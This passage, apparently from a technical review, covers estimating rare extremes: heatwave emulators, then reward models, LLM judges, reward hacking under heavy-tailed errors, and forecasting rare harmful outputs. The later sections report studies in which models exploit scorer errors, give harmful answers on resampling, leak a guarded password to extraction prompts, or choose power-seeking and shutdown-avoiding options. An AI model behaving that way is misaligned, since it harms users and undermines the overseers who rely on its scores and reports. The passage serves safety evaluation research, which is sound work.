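| 50,000 runs of the AI emulator alone | Wrong even for return periods of decades |
| Generalised Pareto fit to 400 simulations | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times as wide |
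| 400 simulations, guided by the emulator | Accurate up to 50,000 years |

For return periods of 10,000 years, the guided method was generally over 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. By one measure for France, though, the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events, which Lancelin and colleagues attributed to sampling error.

The emulator's own extremes were wrong, but it still guided the simulations well because it only had to rank them, while PlaSim produced the heatwaves. A moderately bad ranking wastes computation and makes results vary more between repeated runs. A ranking that misses one of the ways extreme heat develops is a more serious problem, because few simulations will then produce heat that way and the estimated curve will level off too soon, as it did with the usual rule. Repeating the calculation with a different ranking would help reveal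 this problem. Neither repeated runs nor a different ranking would test PlaSim's physics, and Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well its rare heatwaves match real ones. They suggest training emulators on the simulated heatwaves, but have not yet tested whether that helps.

### Building physics into the emulator

A hybrid forecasting model uses physical equations for some processes and a trained network for the rest. NeuralGCM, for example, calculates the large-scale flow of air from equations and uses a network for processes such as cloud formation. The equations apply to storms of any strength, so that part of the model needs no training examples. But the network handles most of the condensation that powers tropical cyclones, so a hybrid could still fail on storms withheld from training. A failure in the network would probably make forecast intensity level off near that of the strongest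 training storm, while a fault in the equations should cause errors in ordinary weather too.

Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events*, take a different kind of knowledge from the physics, namely where the flow is unstable. Extremes in chaotic systems often begin when small disturbances grow unusually fast. Their method runs a cheap, coarse simulation, nudges it towards the accurate one and adds a little random noise to several copies. In one dimension, if disturbances grow at a rate ℓ after allowing for the nudging, the variance Σ of the copies follows

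dΣ/dt = 2ℓΣ + q,

where q is the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. For negative ℓ, the variance settles at q/(2|ℓ|). When ℓ moves from −1 to −0.1, the variance rises tenfold, so a wide spread between the copies marks a state in which disturbances are close to growing. The method feeds the mean and spread of the copies into the network that corrects the coarse simulation, where they scale and shift its internal values.

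Thiel and colleagues tested it on a simplified two-layer model of large-scale flow, with a 128 by 128 grid for the accurate simulation and 24 by 24 for the coarse one. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower is better throughout. Training length is in the model's own time units.

| Correction network | Training length | Mismatch in the whole distribution | Mismatch weighted towards the tails | Error in how often high thresholds are exceeded |
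|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without instability information | 1,000 | 0.004 | 5.3 | 0.117 |
| Without instability information | 50 | 0.071 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| With instability information | 50 | 0.036 | 8.3 | 0.072 |

With a twentieth of the data, the new network estimated the frequency of extremes more accurately than the old one did. The rest of its distribution was still much less accurate than that of the network with the long training run. In a control, replacing the unstable directions with random ones gave larger errors on all six measures, which suggests that the information in the unstable directions helps, not just the extra inputs.

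These results warrant caution. Those in the table use only two noisy copies, a setting from a wider search. In a smaller three-variable test, the best setting reduced the error in the frequency of extremes by 26 percent, from 0.0056 to 0.0041, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.0016. After training, the system runs without the noisy copies and derives the same inputs from the coarse simulation alone, so it no longer measures the instability directly. The short training run also contained few extremes, a milder problem than having none.

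The method relies on the coarse simulation being unstable in the right places. If it isn't, the spread between the copies won't widen before known extremes, or will widen before calm periods. One can check for both problems using the accurate simulation from training. The theory behind the method also assumes small noise and smooth dynamics, so it does not cover shocks or sudden switches between regimes.

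## How reward models and automated judges average over rare harm

Developers of language models use scores to decide which outputs to encourage and which to block. Some scores come from a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements how to rate outputs. Others come from an automated judge, a language model that grades outputs according to written instructions. Both usually give each output a single number, which can hide a small chance of serious harm, just as a single wind forecast hides a small chance of a storm.

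The averaging can happen in three places. A scorer may give an intermediate score to an answer it cannot clearly classify as dangerous or safe. It may also have been trained on the judgements of people who disagreed, and combine their views into one score. Or a developer may average the scores of thousands of answers, most of them harmless, into one figure for the whole model. The developer can still go back to the individual scores in this last case, but in the first two the uncertainty or disagreement is already lost when the scorer produces its score.

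### Uncertainty about a single answer

Suppose a judge rates harm from 1 to 10. A set of cleaning instructions has a 1 percent chance of deserving a 10, because one step might release a toxic gas, and otherwise deserves a 1. Its expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. A scorer that minimises squared error gives this expected score, so it rates the instructions as safer than a rude reply that certainly deserves a 2.

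That ranking is right if each point on the scale represents the same amount of harm. A 2 is then one point above harmless and a 10 is nine points above it, so a 1 percent chance of a 10 adds only 0.09 points on average. Over thousands of such choices, choosing the instructions would do less harm in total.

But a scale that stops at 10 has to put everything from a serious injury to a mass poisoning in its top category. If a 10 is more than 100 times as far above harmless as a 2 is, the instructions do more harm on average than the rude reply. If each point multiplies the harm by a fixed factor, that factor only has to exceed about 1.57 for the ranking to reverse. If harm doubles with every point and a 1 counts as one unit, the expected harm is 6.1 units for the instructions and 2 for the rude reply.

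The remedy is to convert each possible score into an amount of harm before averaging. This requires the probability of each score, which can't be recovered from an average of 1.09 alone, because an answer certain to be very slightly worse than harmless would get the same number. A judge that has to reply with a whole number omits even the extra 0.09. The most probable score for the instructions is 1, and so is the median, so the risk disappears just as the storm did from the median forecast for ten towns.

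### Raters who disagree

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score u and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2.2 points higher wins 90 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

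The model treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines disagreement that has other causes. It defines hidden context as anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what the rater knows. Suppose 90 percent of raters find answer A slightly more useful than answer B, while the other 10 percent know some chemistry and see that A could kill someone. With only these two answers, the fitted score for A is higher than the score for B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if the 10 percent thought A could only stain a carpet, because each rater's choice counts as one vote however severe the harm.

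Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are many answers, a reward model's scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that rates each answer by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. Under those assumptions, an answer's Borda count is also roughly its percentile in each rater's ranking, averaged over all raters.

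Percentiles limit how far an objection can lower an answer's score. If 99 percent of raters put an answer at the 60th percentile and 1 percent put it at the very bottom, its Borda count is 0.594. An answer that everyone puts at the 59th percentile has a count of 0.59 and ranks lower. The 1 percent can't lower the count by more than 0.006, however terrible the harm they foresee.

Training a reward model on comparisons can hide rare harm more than training with squared error does. A model trained by least squares on numerical utilities would learn the average utility, in which a large enough harm to a few people can outweigh a mild benefit to everyone else. Comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The standard method does recover it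 if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Rare harm violates that condition because raters' utilities vary far more for a dangerous answer that most people like than for a dull one.

Ignoring intensity has advantages. If average utility decided the ranking, a few people with extreme views, or one rater willing to exaggerate, could veto anything. Raters can sometimes manipulate the Borda count too, by misreporting which answer they prefer, but no single vote can carry unlimited weight.

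As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)],

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The model can learn the spread from ordinary comparisons because a divisive answer loses to poor answers, and beats excellent ones, more often than an uncontroversial answer with the same mean. Another version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced utilities. Either way, a developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of their distributions, which favours answers that hardly anyone considers bad.

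They tested this on a public set of chatbot comparisons. Raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input did not indicate which standard was used. The test prompts were jailbreaks, designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and each came with one harmful and one safe answer. The last two columns are percentages.

| Reward model | Comparisons used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
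|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Predicting a distribution by itself made the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often. Only ranking by the 1st percentile reduced this. With the categorical version, that ranking nearly halved the rate of harmful preferences compared with a single score, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points.

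These figures describe which of two prepared answers the reward model prefers. They don't show that a chatbot trained on the new scores would give fewer harmful answers, though it presumably would. The test also concerns a conflict between two large halves of the data, whereas an objection that only one rater in a thousand would raise lies below the 1st percentile and would have no effect. Because the training data are still votes, the distribution can show that some raters put an answer at the bottom, but not how bad they think it is.

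### Many answers from one model

Even a perfect judge's scores can hide rare harm when they are averaged across answers. Suppose every answer from one model scores 2 for harm, while another model's answers score 1 except for one in a thousand, which scores 10. The averages are 2 and 1.009, so the second model looks safer, yet it will produce about a thousand answers that score 10 in every million.

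A developer can keep the average from hiding rare harm by also reporting how many answers cross a threshold for harm, or the average score of the worst fraction of answers. The harder problem is that a small evaluation may contain none of the model's rare dangerous answers, and then no summary of its scores will reveal them.

### Whether judges avoid the ends of the scale

A scorer that averages over its own uncertainty should give too few extreme scores. The most detailed test of this comes from a medical study, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), which used a screening test for cognitive impairment in which people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0, for a drawing nobody would recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The study used 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, about 100 for each score. Several language models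 that accept images, including GPT-5, scored the drawings from written rules, and the study compared their scores with those of vision networks trained on the survey's scored drawings.

GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. Yet 92 percent of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the reference, compared with 91 percent for the best vision network, so this common measure of accuracy would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on 386 drawings from Thailand.

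Adding 30 scored examples to the instructions, five for each score, raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22 to 52 percent, but raised the share of 0s only from 35 to 41 percent. Removing the medical language from the instructions, to test whether it made the model cautious about diagnosis, lowered the share of 5s scored correctly to 5 percent and left the share of 0s about the same.

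The compression is well measured on this task, but its cause is unclear. Errors at either end of a scale can only point towards the centre, and grouping cases by their true score makes even a calibrated rater or forecast look too moderate. The best vision network showed the pattern too, with errors towards the centre in 25.6 percent of cases, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5. The two models' slopes of predicted against true scores differed by only 0.049, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. The balanced sample also makes reluctance to give a 0 look like a bigger problem than it would be in ordinary use, because drawings that deserve a 0 make up 16 percent of the sample but less than 1 percent of the survey drawings from which it came.

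Zhang and colleagues argue that the compression is a scoring habit, not a failure of perception, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5. I think these numbers are evidence against that. A rater who could tell the two groups apart but was reluctant to use the top score would save it for the best drawings. GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell them apart by the clinicians' standard, and stretching its scores wouldn't change that. The examples may have helped by showing how clinicians separate the two.

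Whether compression matters depends on how people use the score. The study's screening rule treats scores of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so giving a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, changes no decision. Similarly, if a developer blocks everything that a harm judge scores above 6, giving an 8 instead of a 10 makes no difference. The error becomes a problem if the developer averages the scores or trains a model on them.

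Automated judges of written text differ in the scores they tend to give. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges on a scale of 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small tended to give 4. The clock study cites this paper as evidence of a pull towards the centre, but the judges didn't all lean that way. Their scores also changed with the order of the scoring rules. On one benchmark, listing the rules from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores and 46 percent of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Similarly, *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that judges' scores depend on the numerical range they are told to use.

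Other results are just as mixed. Across 12 judges and 5,000 prompts, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found scores crowded near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B's essay scores stayed close to the average, while human raters used the whole range. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' essay scores rose with human scores at slopes of 0.14 to 0.54, depending on the trait. But replacing the judge's score with a single human rating still gave slopes of only 0.44 to 0.54, because noise in the ratings flattens the slope for people too.

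The evidence therefore better supports the claim that judges use a narrower range of scores than the claim that they generally avoid both ends. For harm, a judge that is generous by default may be worse than one that gives mostly middling scores, because it would rate dangerous answers as nearly harmless. This is speculative, because these studies mostly scored quality. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) did include harmful language, and compared judges' toxicity ratings with human ones. On a scale of 1 to 7, only 20 percent of the judge designs were off by more than 0.2 points on average, but 97 percent had a typical error of more than half a point. Errors that cancel out over a whole dataset can still let an individual toxic message through.

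### Good agreement and poor choices

In best-of-n selection, developers generate several answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a judge can look good overall and still choose badly. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and he compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

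The correlation between the two was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts account for 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's. A judge can therefore achieve a high overall correlation by giving lower scores on prompts that tend to get poor answers, even if it barely distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67 percent of the time.

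Tied scores matter most when one answer is much better or worse than the rest. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. By the same reasoning, if one of four answers is dangerous and the judge rates all four as harmless, the dangerous one will be chosen a quarter of the time. Landesberg measured general quality, so this extension to harm is an inference.

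Easy test cases can hide the weakness. When Landesberg included answers from a model instructed to be unhelpful, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the achieved improvement from 21 to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other answers apart. I expect that testing a harm judge mainly on blatant abuse would similarly make it look better than it is.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly sometimes helps. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised the achieved improvement from 21 to 61 percent, although 500 of the pairs were easy. But when judges chose among four answers by comparing every pair, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. The achieved improvement fell from 26 to 12 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80 to 69 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Such figures depend heavily on the test. With separate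 scores, the achieved improvement was 80 percent for GPT-5 here but 21 percent in the main test.

A better judge is a more dependable remedy. One study compared five judges on about 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt and achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19 percent.

### When a model learns to exploit the scorer

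A reward model's errors can change the behavior of the language model trained on its scores, whereas underestimating a storm doesn't change the storm's course. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake.

Calibration gives little protection against this. Suppose the original model's answers with a predicted quality of 8 really do average 8. Choosing the highest-scoring of several such answers is then safe on average. But training shifts the policy towards answers with high predicted quality, including kinds that were rare or absent in the calibration check, and among these a predicted 8 might average 3.

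To limit the shift, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy P has moved from the original one, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

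To see how the failure works, suppose the error follows a power law and exceeds t with probability t^(−3) under the original policy. Errors above 100 then occur in one output in a million. A policy that produces them once in a hundred outputs raises its average reward by about 1.5, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above 10,000 originally occur in one output in a trillion. Producing them once in ten thousand outputs also raises the average reward by about 1.5, but the divergence is only about 0.002. The further into the tail the policy goes, the less divergence it needs for the same gain. Nearly all its outputs stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a gain of 1.5 would require a divergence of at least 1.5.

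The result is more encouraging for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the policy's average true value without limit. But independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which true value is standard normal and the reward is exact for values above 1 or below −1, but has normal noise added in between. The noise averages zero at every level of true value, so the reward looks unbiased. Yet the highest rewards almost all go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As selection for high reward gets stricter, the average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit (the paper gives 0, but the limit works out to 1).

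Something similar could happen with rare harm if reward models make their largest errors on unusual answers. That is plausible, but this example doesn't show it.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards were also roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model rated unusually highly. Producing the highest-rated sequence in 1 percent of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of 13.35, so it was not an efficient way to exploit the reward model.

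These results are reassuring about those two models but don't rule out the problem in others. Kwa and colleagues only infer from the distribution of rewards that the errors are probably light-tailed, and samples of this size provide little evidence about errors rarer than one in 30,000. Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee safety. Earlier experiments found that a policy's true performance eventually falls as it optimises a reward model harder, a decline that Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value.

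Landesberg measured selection by a fixed judge, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured preferences between prepared answers, and Kwa and colleagues proved theorems and sampled rewards. It is reasonable to infer from these results that averaging in the scores makes a trained model more dangerous, but none of these researchers tested this by training a language model on averaged scores and then counting its rare harmful outputs.

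### What rescaling the scores can change

Stretching harm scores that are too moderate doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, because the answers stay in the same order, as forecasts do when they are stretched. Landesberg checked this by recalibrating five judges' scores with order-preserving maps. The overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23 percent on average, but the achieved improvement changed by −0.3 percentage points.

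Reinforcement learning maximises average reward. Suppose the reward is minus the harm score and a policy can answer in one of two styles. The cautious style always gets a harm score of 2. The bolder style gets a 1 in 99 percent of cases and a 10 in the rest. The average rewards are −2 and −1.09, so training favours the bolder style even though the judge correctly recognises each dangerous answer. If the developer replaces the score of 10 with 1,000, which leaves the order of the individual answers unchanged, the averages become −2 and −10.99, and training favours the cautious style.

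This works only because the judge identified the dangerous answers. If it couldn't distinguish them and gave every bold answer 1.09, any increasing map would still leave 1.09 below 2. The same limit applies to a score that already averages over raters. Rescaling can change how training averages over many outputs, but it can't undo averaging from before the judge or reward model produced its score.

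Stretching all the rewards also loosens the restraint that keeps the policy close to the original model, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Capping the rewards does the opposite and rules out the catastrophic failure that heavy tails make possible. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create its own errors. A trading program whose rewards are capped in both directions receives the same penalty for an enormous loss as for a large one.

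For harm, it seems sensible to cap high rewards but leave severe penalties large. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates, so this should be safer than amplifying both extremes. It would probably also make the model more evasive, because harmless answers wrongly scored as harmful would receive severe penalties too. None of these studies tested such an asymmetric scheme.

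Large penalties for rare outputs also make training erratic. If 1 percent of answers are dangerous and each training step uses 64 answers, about half the steps contain no dangerous answer, so the penalty has no effect on those steps, however large it is.

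## Estimating rare harmful outputs from a small evaluation

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 answers from a language model, and a perfect judge finds none of them harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 that chance is 5 percent, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95 percent confidence. The true rate could still be just below 1 in 1,000, which would produce nearly a million harmful answers in a billion uses.

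Setting the chance of a clean test equal to δ gives the upper bound for N trials without a failure:

p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is close to 3/N. To show that a billion uses would cause no more than one failure on average, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. Any failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. For a failure rate limit of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

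The number of trials should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the two equally likely. To justify release, a test with no failures must then be 100 times less likely with an unsafe model than with a safe one. This takes 915 trials if the unsafe model fails once in 100 uses, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. These figures are consistent with a safe model that fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the safe model never failed, about half as many trials would be enough.

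All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and the test queries resemble those users will send. A hundred answers to each of 30 queries make 3,000 trials, but they are weak evidence of how the model will answer a 31st query.

A developer who finds failures may want to know the chance that the next use will produce a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the bound falls below a level chosen in advance.

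### Rare queries and rare answers

A harmful answer can be rare because few queries produce it, or because a query produces it only once in thousands of attempts. Benchmarks that take one answer per query are poor at finding the second kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

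| Model | One answer, always taking the most probable next word | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. But the results show that a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence of a refusal on every attempt.

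### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to forecast failures that a small evaluation would not contain. The method uses small differences in each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that one sampled answer to the query shows the behaviour in question. A thousand queries, each asked once, may produce no harmful answer, but their elicitation probabilities still differ, and the highest ones indicate how fast the risk grows as more queries arrive.

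The method first converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The inner logarithm spreads out small probabilities, so one in a million and one in a billion are no longer squeezed together near zero. The outer logarithm lets the score take any real value, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

Next, the method ranks the m queries by score and estimates that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest. If S is this fraction, it fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

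log S = aψ + b.

Such a line suits a Gumbel-type tail, at least over a limited range. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the forecast score for the worst of n queries, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million for the top 1 percent of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1 percent. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41.

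| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the evaluation) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (from the evaluation) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The probabilities, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2, each two-thirds of the one before. Asking each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer. The worst query in a million would produce a harmful answer about once every 15 times it was asked.

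The same line also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), of at least one harmful answer when users send each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. It is 63 percent for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The elicitation probability was usually the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to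 90,000 queries. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the highest ones.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the line and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The line underestimated the worst query in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. This supports fitting the tail separately, because the worst queries were hard to predict from the bulk of the queries.

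A factor of 50 is still a large error. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger evaluations were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

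The probability of the fixed sentence leaves out answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell from 1.7 to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also much higher, which limits how large the error can be on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were still wrong by an average of 17 percentage points.

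They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. On individual questions, the line's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would most need the forecast when no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were closer together, at 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

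The line is fitted to only ten points, then extrapolated to a thousand times as many queries. A slope fitted this way has a standard error of roughly 45 percent. If the line in the worked example still passed through the score at 1,000 queries, an error of that size would change the forecast for a million queries from 6.5 percent to about 2 or 36 percent. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals.

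### Why the forecast can be too low

Real users send more varied queries than one model asked to write about one substance. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured risk as the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

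They split the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds.

The noise comes from which queries happen to be in the evaluation and the deployment. Apart from its scale, its distribution is the same for every model, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but the average rate on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. High scores therefore look more common than they are, and the line rises too steeply. This bias may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time. Using different estimates of how rare each score is can remove the bias, but not the scatter.

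Curvature can make the forecast too low or too high. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes, because the worst scores rise above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

The last term covers kinds of query that are common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the evaluation. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. About 87 percent of evaluations with 44 prompts would contain none of them, and the line would then be fitted only to the milder prompts. This error always makes the forecast too low. Fitting the line better can't remove this error if the model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on the rare ones.

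### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a larger set that represents deployment. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small set, measure how far the highest scores in the larger set lie from it, and adjust the model to reduce the squared distance. They also add a penalty to keep the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

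Without a further safeguard, training can make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, for example, raising the risk on evaluation prompts brings the forecast closer to the actual risk on the worst deployment prompts. In one run without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The safeguard includes a prompt's contribution to the update only when that contribution would lower the prompt's risk. An update can still raise the risk on other prompts because the same network handles them all, so Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the risk after training.

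In the main language experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, received a password in its system prompt with an instruction never to reveal it, and the user prompts were attempts to extract the password. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Three alternatives each gave a factor below 6: training the model only to leak less, correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards, and combining the two. In the other main experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. There the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The method did better only after a correction to the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

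These factors refer to squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller. The password experiment also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small.

A version that changes the model as little as possible is closer to what a developer would need for a model that is otherwise ready. It lets a prompt's risk rise to its original level, penalises any further increase, and limits how much training can compress the tail. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out from training.

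A model might also learn to look safe only on the score used in training. The password score covered just the first word fragment of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The fine-tuned model never leaked the password, while the original model leaked it in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first fragment.

That is good evidence against one way of gaming the score, but the method still depends on what the training prompts include. Schwarzer and Niekum included the rare, dangerous kinds of input in both training and testing, but an attack that nobody anticipated would be missing from both.

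### Importance sampling

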